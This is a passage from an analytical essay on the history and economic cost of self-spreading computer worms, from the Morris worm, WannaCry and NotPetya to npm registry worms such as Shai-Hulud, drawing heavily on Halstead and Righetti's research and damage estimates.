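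The suggestion that Morris wanted to clog the network is hard to reconcile with the worm's design and his own conduct. Someone with that aim would have no reason to make the worm check for duplicate copies, or to call a friend for help when the duplicates piled up. The best reading is that Morris intended the break-ins and the wide spread, foresaw that duplicate copies could crash machines, and tried to prevent it, but underestimated how many there would be. The evidence that harm exceeded intent is stronger for Morris than for WannaCry or NotPetya.

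Morris's worm did no permanent damage because he had left out a destructive payload, but it would have spread just as uncontrollably with one. Experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while it altered them.

### The leak of EternalBlue

The two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, both depended on EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built and lost. EternalBlue broke into Windows computers through a flaw in the system's file-sharing service, needed no action by the user, and gave the attacker full control of the machine. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14.

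The March patch protected machines against EternalBlue, but many owners had not installed it. WannaCry appeared four weeks after the exploit leaked, and NotPetya about six weeks after that. The NSA had built EternalBlue for its own operations and surely didn't intend either outbreak, but it lost control of the exploit before anyone released a worm. It is fair to ask whether the NSA should have foreseen the loss, since it kept a powerful exploit for a flaw in software that ran on hundreds of millions of machines.

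### WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on May 12, 2017. Each copy attacked machines on its own network and also tried random addresses across the internet. It encrypted the victim's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after three days. The American and British governments attributed the attack to North Korea in December 2017, and in 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with taking part in it.

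WannaCry failed as a way of making money. Ransomware gangs usually give each victim a separate bitcoin address so that they can tell who has paid. The security company Symantec found that WannaCry contained code for this, but a bug made it use the same three addresses for everyone. The attackers could see payments arrive but had no automatic way to match them to infected machines. Word soon spread that paying was unlikely to bring the files back. By August the three addresses had received only about $140,000, although the outbreak had infected some 230,000 machines.

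The off switch was just as carelessly designed. Each copy first tried to contact a web address with a long, meaningless name, and shut itself down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the name and registered it for about $10, mainly to count the infected machines trying to contact it. New copies then got an answer and shut down. The outbreak had lasted about seven hours.

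Hutchins thought the check was a badly designed way to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a closed test environment that answers every request, including requests for addresses that don't exist. An answer from a nonexistent address would therefore be a sign that somebody was studying the malware. Other malware generates new names for each check, so nobody can register them in advance. WannaCry always used the same name, so anyone could trigger its kill switch by registering that name.

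WannaCry's authors may also have wanted a way to stop the worm themselves. If so, the kill switch was deliberate, but anyone could trigger it by registering its domain name. Halstead and Righetti treat the switch as accidental, which seems more likely, because people who planned to use it could have registered the name first and kept the site offline until they needed it.

The switch did not restore files that the worm had already encrypted. It also failed at many companies that route their web traffic through an intermediate server. WannaCry could not use such servers, so copies on those networks got no answer and kept running.

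### Was WannaCry released early?

The flaws in WannaCry's code led Hutchins to suggest that it got out before its authors meant to release it, a possibility Halstead and Righetti mention. If he is right, the outbreak was an accident, and we know little about what its authors would have done with a finished version.

WannaCry's flaws do make it look unfinished. Symantec reported that a version that fixed the payment bug appeared soon after the first, too late to help most victims. But rushed software is common, and criminals also release it deliberately.

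WannaCry's earlier versions suggest another possible explanation for its failed payment system. Symantec also found versions from February to April 2017 that spread with stolen passwords and reached only a handful of organisations. With so few victims, the attackers could match payments to machines by hand. Adding EternalBlue made the spread thousands of times larger, but the attackers did not make ransom collection work at that scale. This explanation does not require an accidental release, but it does not account for the kill switch. The evidence is too limited to settle the question.

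In one sense WannaCry did less than its authors wanted, since they presumably hoped for many paying victims and got a short outbreak and very little money. It also did much less than the code could have done with a different check at the start. Kryptos Logic, Hutchins's employer, found that the exploit usually crashed Windows XP machines instead of infecting them, which also limited the spread.

WannaCry exceeded its authors' aims mainly in how much harm it did for each dollar they collected. They meant to lock files, and they must have foreseen that an indiscriminate worm would also lock files at hospitals and factories. They probably did not foresee that most victims would have no reliable way to buy their files back, which increased the damage to victims and also left the attackers worse off.

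Copies of WannaCry kept circulating for years. Sophos, another security company, reported in 2019 that nearly all the versions it was still detecting bypassed the kill switch. But their ransomware component was corrupted and could not encrypt anything. Somebody had evidently altered the worm to keep it spreading, and the later infections would have been a second disaster if the ransomware had worked.

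### NotPetya

NotPetya started on June 27, 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day. In February 2018, Britain, the United States and several allies attributed the attack to the Russian military. Britain said the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors. In October 2020, a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for a series of attacks that included NotPetya. None of them has stood trial, and Russia denies responsibility.

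The attackers broke into the company that made M.E.Doc, a program that a large share of Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes, and hid a back door in its software updates. On June 27 they used it to install NotPetya on customers' computers. Nobody had to open an attachment, and the malware came from a supplier that customers trusted.

Once inside a network, NotPetya spread using two of the leaked NSA exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, which made the March patch much less useful. If an administrator had recently logged in to an infected machine, the worm could take the administrator's password and enter every other machine that accepted it, patched or not.

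NotPetya then restarted the computer, usually within an hour, and encrypted the index that records where each file is on the disk. The screen showed a demand for $300 and an identification code that the victim was supposed to email to the attackers. Researchers found that the code was random and unrelated to the encryption key, so the attackers could not have used it to restore the disk. This made NotPetya in effect a wiper, which is malware that destroys data. The email provider also closed the attackers' account the same day.

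NotPetya searched for machines on the networks its host was already connected to and, unlike WannaCry, did not try random addresses across the internet. Halstead and Righetti describe it as designed to limit damage to Ukraine. The main evidence is this restriction and the choice of a Ukrainian tax program, M.E.Doc, as its entry point. But company networks cross national borders, and the antivirus company ESET found that victims abroad had private network links to branches or business partners in Ukraine. The vulnerable machines therefore included much of what was connected to any computer running M.E.Doc.

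According to Andy Greenberg's reporting for *Wired*, NotPetya entered the Danish shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Odesa office that had M.E.Doc installed, then spread through the company's worldwide network. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had spent ten days reinstalling 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

Maersk nearly lost the means to rebuild as well. About 150 of its servers, called domain controllers, held the records of who could log in to what. They copied these records to each other so any one could fail without harm, but Maersk had no separate backup. NotPetya wiped every domain controller except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Staff flew its data to Britain and rebuilt the network from it.

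NotPetya had no kill switch. Researchers discovered that creating a file with a certain name protected a machine, but somebody had to do this on each machine before the worm arrived. The outbreak ended because administrators unplugged their networks or the worm had already infected every machine it could reach. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers on July 4, a week after the outbreak began, to prevent another attack by the same route.

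### Accident, recklessness or message

The best argument that the attackers lost control of NotPetya is that its victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz, and no one has explained why Russian military intelligence would want to hit them. ESET's researchers concluded at the time that the attackers had underestimated how far the malware could spread. Halstead and Righetti also class the damage in Russia as unforeseen and add that a substantial part of NotPetya's total damage may have been accidental.

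The attackers had some reason to expect NotPetya to stay mostly within Ukraine. In May 2017 another piece of ransomware, XData, had reached its victims through M.E.Doc and spread inside their networks with stolen passwords. ESET, which linked XData to the same group, found almost all of its victims in Ukraine. But NotPetya could also spread using EternalBlue, which XData did not have.

The American and British governments called NotPetya "reckless", and several facts support them. WannaCry had shown six weeks earlier how fast a worm using EternalBlue could spread. Many foreign companies file taxes in Ukraine, so anyone who attacked users of the Ukrainian tax program M.E.Doc could expect to hit them. According to ESET, the back door in M.E.Doc could read the official registration number of each company using the program, so the attackers could tell victims apart. They still released a worm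 that spread indiscriminately.

They could also have made the malware check a computer's language or keyboard settings and avoid computers in certain countries, as criminals in the region often do. Researchers who analyzed NotPetya reported no such check. A check would not have protected every Russian company, but it would have been easy to write, and its absence suggests that the attackers did not care much about the risk.

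Some people think the damage abroad was intended. Craig Williams, a researcher at Cisco, told *Wired* that NotPetya was a political message to companies that bad things would happen to them if they did business in Ukraine. This explains why the attackers chose a program that foreign firms in Ukraine would also use. It doesn't explain the damage to Rosneft, unless the attackers considered Russian losses acceptable.

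Recklessness fits the evidence best. Attackers able to hijack a software supplier must have known that multinational companies connect their offices to each other, so some damage outside Ukraine was foreseeable, and they probably foresaw it. They are much less likely to have expected to halt the world's largest container line or hit Russia's largest oil company. Halstead and Righetti's "unforeseen" is therefore reasonable for the victims in Russia, but too generous if applied to all the damage outside Ukraine.

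The indictment does little to settle this, because prosecutors did not need to establish how large an outbreak each officer had expected. They accused the officers of conspiring to deploy destructive malware for Russia's strategic benefit, and described losses at a Pennsylvania hospital system and other American victims. Announcing the charges, a senior Justice Department official accused Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented damage", which describes carelessness as much as purpose.

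### When a worm spreads too far to be useful

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected far more machines than any of these worms but did much less harm than its size suggested. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and Halstead and Righetti put the number of infected machines at about 10 million. Its makers apparently wanted money. The worm added each machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that can send spam or flood websites with traffic.

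Each copy looked for instructions at a list of 250 web addresses that changed every day. The owners needed to register only one of them to send out instructions. But the outbreak was so large that a coalition of companies and researchers began registering or blocking the addresses in advance. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the coalition tried to block those too. In April 2009 some machines did receive a spam program and fake antivirus software. Halstead and Righetti say that fear of prosecution kept the owners from ever using the botnet for a significant attack.

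Conficker therefore spread further than its makers could use. A botnet of 100,000 machines might have earned them more, because fewer people would have been looking for them. If a worm needs instructions from its owners to do harm, a very large outbreak can reduce the damage by making it too dangerous for them to send any. NotPetya needed no instructions, because its payload ran automatically on every machine and made the disks unreadable before anyone in Moscow could have reconsidered.

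A payload can also limit the damage a worm does after its authors lose control of where it spreads. Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme, spread well beyond its target and infected roughly 100,000 computers by September 2010. Its payload was built to sabotage centrifuges and ran only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, so on nearly all the other machines the worm did little except copy itself.

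A worm's reach and its damage therefore need separate limits. Morris and, on the favourable reading, NotPetya's developers relied on limiting how their worms copied themselves, which is hard to get right because it depends on how thousands of unfamiliar machines are connected and how the copies interact. Stuxnet's developers programmed each copy to do damage only if the machine it had reached matched a description of the target. This requires detailed knowledge of the target and a wish to spare everyone else, and an attacker who wants ransoms from as many victims as possible has no use for such a check.

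### How often worms exceed their authors' aims

A few famous cases cannot show how often worms do more damage than their authors intended. The closest thing to a systematic record is a list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023 that Halstead and Righetti adapt from the insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer. For five of them, the author's aim is unknown, so we cannot say whether the damage exceeded it. About a quarter may have been attempts at broad destruction, in which case a very harmful outbreak was what the author wanted. Only two, NotPetya and the email worm Yaha, were clearly attempts to damage a narrow target.

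The list better supports a weaker claim, that a worm can do serious harm without a destructive payload. Only 4 of the 17 damaged data. Melissa, Slammer and Sasser did their damage through traffic alone, much as the Morris worm overloaded machines with copies of itself. An author who means no harm can still cause a lot of it by making such a worm spread too well.

The list also leaves out most of the worms that stayed within their authors' limits. It includes only worms that affected a significant number of companies and that some public source claimed caused more than $800 million in damage. The list therefore shows that an author's restraint does not always prevent a very harmful outbreak, but it cannot be used to estimate how often that restraint works.

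## Why large worms became rare after 2005

Large worms nearly stopped appearing after 2005, even though far more computers are now online and far more of the economy depends on them, which should have made worms more dangerous. Johansmeyer, the insurance researcher who compiled the list of 17 major worms, thinks the "big one" has "probably already come and gone". If he is right, worms are mostly a problem of the past and a poor guide to future danger. That makes it important to know why they became rare and whether the reason still holds.

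### The record and its faults

*Perception Shapes Reality* (Johansmeyer, 2024) lists 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, and Halstead and Righetti class 17 of them as worms. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004. Only Storm Worm (2007), Conficker (2008), WannaCry and NotPetya (both 2017) came later, so the rate fell from about two a year to about one every five years.

An event must pass the $800 million threshold and have hit a "significant" number of companies. Johansmeyer never defined "significant" exactly, but Halstead and Righetti, who asked him, report that more than 10 victims would plausibly count and more than 25 definitely would.

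*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) extended the list to 24 events. The longer list has the same 17 worms, and none of its four newest entries is a worm. They are a mass data theft through the file-transfer program MOVEit, ransomware attacks on the suppliers Change Healthcare and CDK, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which wasn't an attack.

The dollar figures are much less trustworthy than the dates. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates of the damage from the email worm SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer uses $37 billion, or $73 billion in 2025 dollars, which is a fifth of the total for all 24 events. The Melissa worm's creator admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million of damage. Johansmeyer sets aside a matching FBI figure as an outlier and uses $1.3 billion. At $80 million, Melissa would not be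 on the list. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he chose $1 billion, which he called "loosely ring-fenced guesswork", because his only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion".

Many of the largest early estimates came from Mi2g, a security firm that never published its methods. Johansmeyer considers Mi2g fairly credible, but Halstead and Righetti argue more convincingly that it is not. Mi2g's figures imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while an annual survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found 1.6-fold growth. Applying the survey's growth rate to Mi2g's 1999 total gives about $4 billion for 2003 instead of $120 billion.

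This also weakens the count of worms. Halstead and Righetti say they found no reason to think the bias in the estimates changed over time, but their own criticism of Mi2g is one. If Mi2g inflated its figures around 2003, that would have pushed extra worms over the $800 million threshold in the years when the list has the most worms. On the other hand, the list omits Blaster, which infected at least several hundred thousand Windows machines in August 2003.

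Large worms did become rarer. Researchers measured Code Red and Slammer directly, and early email worms reportedly infected millions of machines each. Apart from Conficker and the two worms of 2017, nothing on that scale has hit ordinary office and home computers since Storm. But Johansmeyer's finding that 82% of all losses came before 2005 is weak evidence of how steep the decline was.

### Better defences

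Ten of the 17 worms spread mainly by email, so mail filtering closed the most common route. Microsoft introduced a filter called SmartScreen in 2003, and by 2004 it was catching more than 90% of spam. A filter can stop a worm without blocking every message. If each infected machine would otherwise infect five others, blocking 90% of the infected messages cuts that to an average of 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. The filter probably caught a smaller share of a new worm's messages at first, but a large mail provider only has to recognise a worm once to block it for all its users. Mail programs also began to block attachments that could run as programs, which many of these worms relied on.

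Firewalls helped stop network worms, as filters helped stop worms sent by email. A firewall blocks incoming connections that the user's computer didn't ask for. Windows XP had one from the start, but it was off by default until Service Pack 2, a major update in August 2004. The Sasser worm had spread a few months earlier through an open network port, and a properly configured firewall stopped it. A worm that probes random addresses can't connect to a machine behind a firewall, so firewalls leave the worm fewer machines to infect and slow its spread. They help much less inside an office network, where computers accept connections from each other to share files and where NotPetya did its damage.

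Patching mattered because Code Red, Slammer, Sasser, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya all used flaws that the software's maker had already fixed. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms, and the next year it made automatic updates the default in Windows XP. Halstead and Righetti cite figures showing that the share of up-to-date users rose from 5% to 90%. For a worm that searches at random, cutting the unpatched share from 95% to 10% divides R₀, the number of machines each copy goes on to infect, by more than nine. Machines remain vulnerable until the patch is installed, however, and Sasser appeared only 17 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used.

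Microsoft also made flaws harder to exploit. The imaginary printer worm worked because the computer treated excess data as instructions. Service Pack 2 let Windows mark parts of memory as data only, on processors that supported this. Windows Vista, in 2007, began to load system code at unpredictable addresses, so attackers could no longer be sure where it was. An exploit that uses the wrong address usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Halstead and Righetti, citing Google's security researchers, think an attacker would now probably need a chain of three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone.

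Malware accordingly took more work to write. Calleja and colleagues, whom Halstead and Righetti cite, estimated that the average program in their sample took about one person-month to write in 2000 and about ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU, the email worm of 2000, took two person-weeks. Some of the increase may reflect extra features rather than tougher targets.

Microsoft made most of these changes within about two years, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Even after these changes, professional criminals built Conficker, which infected about 10 million machines four years after Service Pack 2. Better defences explain why lone hackers stopped producing large worms, but not why capable gangs stopped too.

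### Better ways to make money

The people who wrote ILOVEYOU and Sasser apparently wanted to prove their skill. Later attackers mostly wanted money, and a worm is a poor way to get it. Ransomware gangs often negotiate at length with each victim, so a few companies that can pay millions are worth more to them than 200,000 computer owners who might each pay $300. A worm also attracts far more police attention.

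North Korean hackers made very little from the WannaCry worm and far more from targeted attacks. They stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and, in 2025, up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

Some criminals had EternalBlue before WannaCry appeared and chose to use it less conspicuously. The security company Proofpoint found that a campaign called Adylkuzz was using the exploit to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers. The campaign may have reached hundreds of thousands of computers, and few owners noticed anything except that their computer was slow.

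If most attackers stopped because they could no longer build large worms, anything that makes building them easier could bring the worms back. Making it easier would matter less if attackers stopped because they had found something more profitable.

### The shortage of elite exploits

Halstead and Righetti favour the first explanation. They argue that making an elite exploit is by far the hardest part of causing another WannaCry, and that few attackers can do it, though they leave open whether a worm without one could do comparable harm. They classify only 5 of the 17 worms as using such an exploit: Nimda, Sasser, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. The other 12 spread through email attachments or flaws in less common software. Elite exploits therefore became the bottleneck only after defenders had closed these easier routes.

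Prices support the argument that few professional hackers can write elite exploits. Brokers who resell to governments offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, whereas a ransomware or wiper payload sells for about $1,000. If ordinary professional hackers could write elite exploits, tens of thousands of potential sellers would soon drive the price down. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that this labour cost very roughly $180,000 to $910,000, depending on how many people worked on it.

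A Google database lists zero-day exploits that defenders have caught in use. A search of it found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. Their developers were the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware, and one prize-winning researcher. The true numbers must be higher, because an exploit enters the database only if somebody detects it.

Their best evidence is the leak of the NSA's tools in April 2017, which they treat as a natural experiment. There had been no major worm for eight years, but two appeared within 11 weeks of the leak making elite exploits available to everyone. If two worms had occurred at random times in the 15 years from 2009 to 2023, the chance of both falling in those 11 weeks would be about 1 in 5,500. Both worms contained the leaked exploit, so the calculation is hardly needed to link them to the leak. The attackers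 also seem to have been waiting for an exploit like it. Work on NotPetya had reportedly begun in December 2016, and in February 2017 researchers had found an early version of WannaCry that could not spread by itself.

The leak clearly made these two outbreaks possible at the size they reached. It is weaker evidence that obtaining exploits is the only serious obstacle. Russia and North Korea carried out the attacks, and Halstead and Righetti are unsure whether the two states lacked elite exploits of their own or were saving them for espionage. A spy agency loses nothing by using a leaked exploit when a patch is already available.

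Anyone could download EternalBlue after April 14, including thousands of hackers who would presumably have liked to cause another WannaCry, but none of them did. Halstead and Righetti accept that the remaining work of building a worm may have been too hard for lone hackers in the short time before most machines had the patch. But somebody managed part of it. EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked NSA tools, appeared about a month after the leak. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks after the press noticed it. Nobody knows how skilled that person or team was.

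### BlueKeep, the worm that never came

BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote desktop feature of older Windows versions, is a harder test for the bottleneck argument. It let an attacker take full control of a computer remotely, without any action by the user. Microsoft patched it in May 2019 and, because it feared another WannaCry, took the unusual step of also patching Windows XP, which it no longer supported. The NSA issued its own warning. Two weeks after the patch, security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found about 950,000 machines still vulnerable.

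In September 2019, a working exploit for BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows Remote Desktop, became public in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security. Over the following weeks, attackers used the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners, but many of the attacks crashed their targets. No large worm followed BlueKeep or SMBGhost, a flaw in Windows file sharing that caused similar alarm in 2020.

One reason is that the public BlueKeep exploit was unreliable. The attacker had to specify the type of target machine, and a wrong setting usually caused a crash. A worm needs the right setting thousands of times, without human help. The public exploit also came four months after the patch, compared with one month for EternalBlue. BlueKeep therefore doesn't refute Halstead and Righetti, but it shows that a public exploit with most of the "elite" features must also be reliable and appear while many machines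 are still unpatched to produce a large worm.

Halstead and Righetti's expert reviewers also suggested ways a worm could work without an elite exploit. It could combine many weaker exploits, infect visitors to popular websites, or change its own code to get round defences. Halstead and Righetti's estimates don't include any of these methods. NotPetya used stolen passwords to get into patched machines, and it entered Ukraine through a software update.

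### Fear of blowback and prosecution

Some attackers who could build a large worm have good reasons not to. In November 2003 Microsoft set up a reward fund for information about worm authors, and informants soon led the police to Sven Jaschan, the German student who wrote Sasser. Gangs in countries that tolerate them have to avoid provoking the government. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it made arrests over the attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, which had caused a diplomatic incident. A worm that spreads at random could also infect its makers' host country. Halstead and Righetti know of no criminal group that has released a worm designed to damage as many systems as possible.

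States that release worms risk hitting themselves and their allies. NotPetya damaged Russian companies, and Russia has apparently not released a comparable worm since, even during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when it had the strongest motive. It used many wipers instead. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks in roughly the first six weeks of the war, which destroyed files on hundreds of systems, whereas NotPetya had infected perhaps 670,000.

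Most of the 2022 wipers did not copy themselves. The attackers broke into each organisation and often used its own administration tools to install the wiper on every machine. HermeticWiper, which struck the day before the invasion, was a partial exception. The antivirus company ESET found that it came with a worm, HermeticWizard, that looked for new machines only on the local network. Microsoft thought Russia was confining its wipers to particular networks in Ukraine to avoid another NotPetya.

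That is plausible, but there are other explanations. An intruder who already controls a company's network doesn't need a worm to wipe it. Halstead and Righetti also point out that Russia may have lacked a suitable exploit, or had better uses for one.

Attackers who avoided worms still caused damage outside their target country. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian attackers broke into the management system for KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by Viasat, and ordered its modems to overwrite their own memory. This disabled thousands of modems in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote link to 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. The attack did not need a worm to spread this widely because a single management system could send commands to every modem.

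Restraint is a fragile protection because it depends on who has the means to release a large worm. Governments and established gangs have a lot to lose if a worm gets out of control. The lone hackers who probably wrote many of the early worms had much less to lose, and they stopped because they lacked the ability to continue.

### The return of worms in software registries

Since 2025, self-spreading code has returned through the public registries where programmers download packages of ready-made code, a route that doesn't require a sophisticated exploit. One of the largest registries is npm, which hosts JavaScript packages. Installing one package can bring in hundreds of others that it depends on, and each can run a script on the programmer's machine during installation.

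The Shai-Hulud worm exploits this arrangement. When a programmer installs an infected package, its script searches the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it finds a token that can publish to npm, the worm adds itself to the packages that programmer maintains and publishes new versions of them. Everyone who installs those versions runs the worm.

According to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025), the worm's first outbreak, in September 2025, compromised about 180 packages. GitHub, which runs npm, later reported removing more than 500. It also blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. This worked because every infected package had to pass through one registry, whereas there was no central point at which anyone could block Code Red.

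The worm returned in November. CyberScoop reported almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed code repositories in less than 24 hours. According to The Hacker News (2025), the exposure was wider partly because the new version ran before installation had finished. The timing may have been deliberate, since npm was due to revoke its old, long-lived access tokens on December 9.

Revoking old tokens did not end the outbreaks. On May 11, 2026, attackers hijacked the automated process that builds and publishes the TanStack packages. Akamai reported that the infection soon spread to packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the method required no stolen credential and that the infected packages carried valid certificates of origin. Copies of the worm's source code appeared online on May 12, so any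 competent attacker could reuse it. On May 19, attackers published infected versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.

A related worm, ChainDrop, followed in August. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported over 400 infected packages. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news item, gives 444 packages and 2,212 infected releases. The security company Aikido, quoted in TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, found 1,381 infected releases across at least 868 packages. Aikido counted more packages but fewer releases than the Russian item, so neither count can simply be an earlier stage of the other.

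The figure of two billion monthly installs for ChainDrop can't be compared with the number of machines that earlier worms infected. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and a machine is at risk only if it fetches an infected version before the registry removes it. The outbreak began with version 6.0.0 of keyv, a package with 154 million downloads a week, but under npm's usual rules, a project that asks for version 5 does not move to version 6 automatically.

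Smaller incidents have continued. In September, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that a known version of the Shai-Hulud worm had got past npm's malware scanning in four releases. In October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reported another compromise, at Tensorlake.

Registry worms are the best evidence that a worm can spread widely without elite exploits. They are weaker evidence that another NotPetya is close, because they mainly steal credentials and reach programmers' machines and build systems, not every computer in an office. However, their payload is easy to change. Koi Security, which analysed the November 2025 version, found that it tried to delete everything in the user's home directory if it could not steal credentials or establish itself on the machine.

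## What the outbreaks cost in money and lives

When a worm wrecks a company's computers, much of the loss comes from interrupted work. Nuance, which transcribes dictation for hospitals, put its loss from NotPetya at $92 million, of which $68 million was lost revenue and $24 million was the cost of restoring its systems. The split was more even at the food company Mondelez, where investigating the attack and rebuilding networks accounted for $84 million of the $180 million loss.

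Few companies stop completely. Maersk handled about 80% of its normal volume by hand while it reinstalled its machines, but it still lost about $300 million, or some $6,000 for each PC and server. FedEx lost $400 million, and its European subsidiary TNT Express was still doing some work by hand six weeks after the attack. The advertising group WPP lost only $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully connected to each other.

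Companies that the worm never reached can lose money too. The drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines. A factory waiting for parts in a Maersk container may have to halt production even if its own computers work. In a conference discussion of the study *Pirates without Borders*, Gofman (2020) added that a company short of cash after an attack may give its customers less time to pay and take longer to pay its suppliers. These losses are hard to count because nobody has to report them as damage from a cyberattack.

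### What NotPetya cost

Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one study that estimated NotPetya's cost and explained its method. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) went through company filings and more than 4,500 news articles to find listed companies the worm had hit. They identified eight, with reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. Merck reported the largest loss, $670 million.

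They then traced 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies and compared their profits with those of similar-sized companies in the same industry and country. For example, two American firms might both make medical equipment, but one ships with Maersk and the other with a competitor the worm didn't infect. If their profits moved together until 2017 and the Maersk customer then fell behind, the gap is an estimate of what it lost through Maersk. This comparison is more convincing than most of its kind because the worm reached Maersk through a Ukrainian tax program, which had nothing to do with how well an American customer was doing.

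The customers' annual operating profits, as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what the median company in the sample earned. Customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry accounted for the fall, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Crosignani and colleagues found no clear loss among suppliers or among the customers' own customers. The customers coped by spending their cash reserves and drawing on bank credit, and they did not cut jobs or investment.

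The study estimates the customers' lost profits at $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, and describes this estimate as conservative. Together, the direct losses and lost profits total $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

The $7.3 billion estimate is very uncertain. The study's published averages imply that the customers earned about $560 billion a year in total, and $7.3 billion is 1.3% of that. But the regression found a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the ratio of profits to assets, which is a much bigger change. The customers owned about $9 trillion of assets, so a fall of that size at every one of them would total about $118 billion, a fifth of their profits. That is surely too high, because the regression weights small and large customers equally, while the largest quarter of customers own about 80% of the assets and probably have more suppliers to fall back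 on. The true loss could be well above $7.3 billion, or below it, since the margin of error on the 1.3-point fall runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points.

Some other biases raise the total, and others lower it. The total overstates the world's losses because some of the victims' business went to rivals or was only delayed. The consumer goods company Beiersdorf, for example, moved €35 million of sales from the second quarter to the third. The comparison with unaffected companies can also count a loss twice. If one equipment maker loses $10 million of profit to its rival, the gap between them widens by $20 million, although their combined profit is unchanged.

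The total is too low because it leaves out Russia, governments, hospitals, unlisted companies and Ukraine, which had about 75% of the infections. It also leaves out the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain and the law firm DLA Piper, for which the supply-chain data were missing. Halstead and Righetti calculate that adding Ukraine, adjusting for its lower incomes, would raise the total to roughly $17 billion.

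Halstead and Righetti also estimated the worldwide cost from Ukraine's losses. The country's finance minister claimed that NotPetya had cost 0.5% of GDP, about $560 million, which is roughly $1,100 for each of some 500,000 infected machines in Ukraine. If the cost per machine in other countries rises in line with income per person, the worldwide total is only $2.6 billion. Both inputs are unreliable. The infection count comes from one anonymous expert at a security company, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations" in the same article that quoted the minister. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the study of supply chains and settle on about $10 billion.

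Counting losses in dollars also makes Ukraine's share look small. Income per person there was a tenth to a twentieth of that in the other affected countries, so a loss that adds little to the world total may have badly hurt the people who bore it.

Most articles about NotPetya put its cost at $10 billion, a figure that predates all of these calculations. It comes from Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, whom *Wired* cited in 2018. Nobody has published how it was calculated. Crosignani and colleagues' total of $9.1 billion is close, but it only weakly supports the figure because it covers just eight companies and their customers. About $10 billion is a sensible estimate, but $5 billion or $20 billion would fit the evidence about as well.

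### What WannaCry cost

WannaCry's cost is harder to determine. Halstead and Righetti found no systematic attempt to calculate it and made their own estimate of $1 billion to $4 billion.

The $4 billion estimate assumes that each of WannaCry's 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, estimated at about $17,000. It is intended as an upper limit, because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and owners could sometimes recover their files. But it isn't a strict limit, because it covers only the first seven hours of infections and carries over all the uncertainty about NotPetya.

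The $1 billion figure starts from the NHS, England's health service, one of the few victims with published figures. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) valued the work that infected hospitals lost in the week of the attack at £5.9 million. The government's estimate of £92 million consisted of £19 million of lost output, £0.5 million for IT support during the attack and about £72 million for recovery over the following weeks, according to MobiHealthNews' *WannaCry attack cost the NHS an estimated £92m*.

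The two estimates differ so much mainly because Ghafur and colleagues left out the cost of repairing computers. They also measured the fall in hospital work, whereas the government assumed that the attack had disrupted about 1% of all services, including family doctors. One London hospital group, Barts Health, put its loss at £4.8 million, counting lost income and the cost of outside experts.

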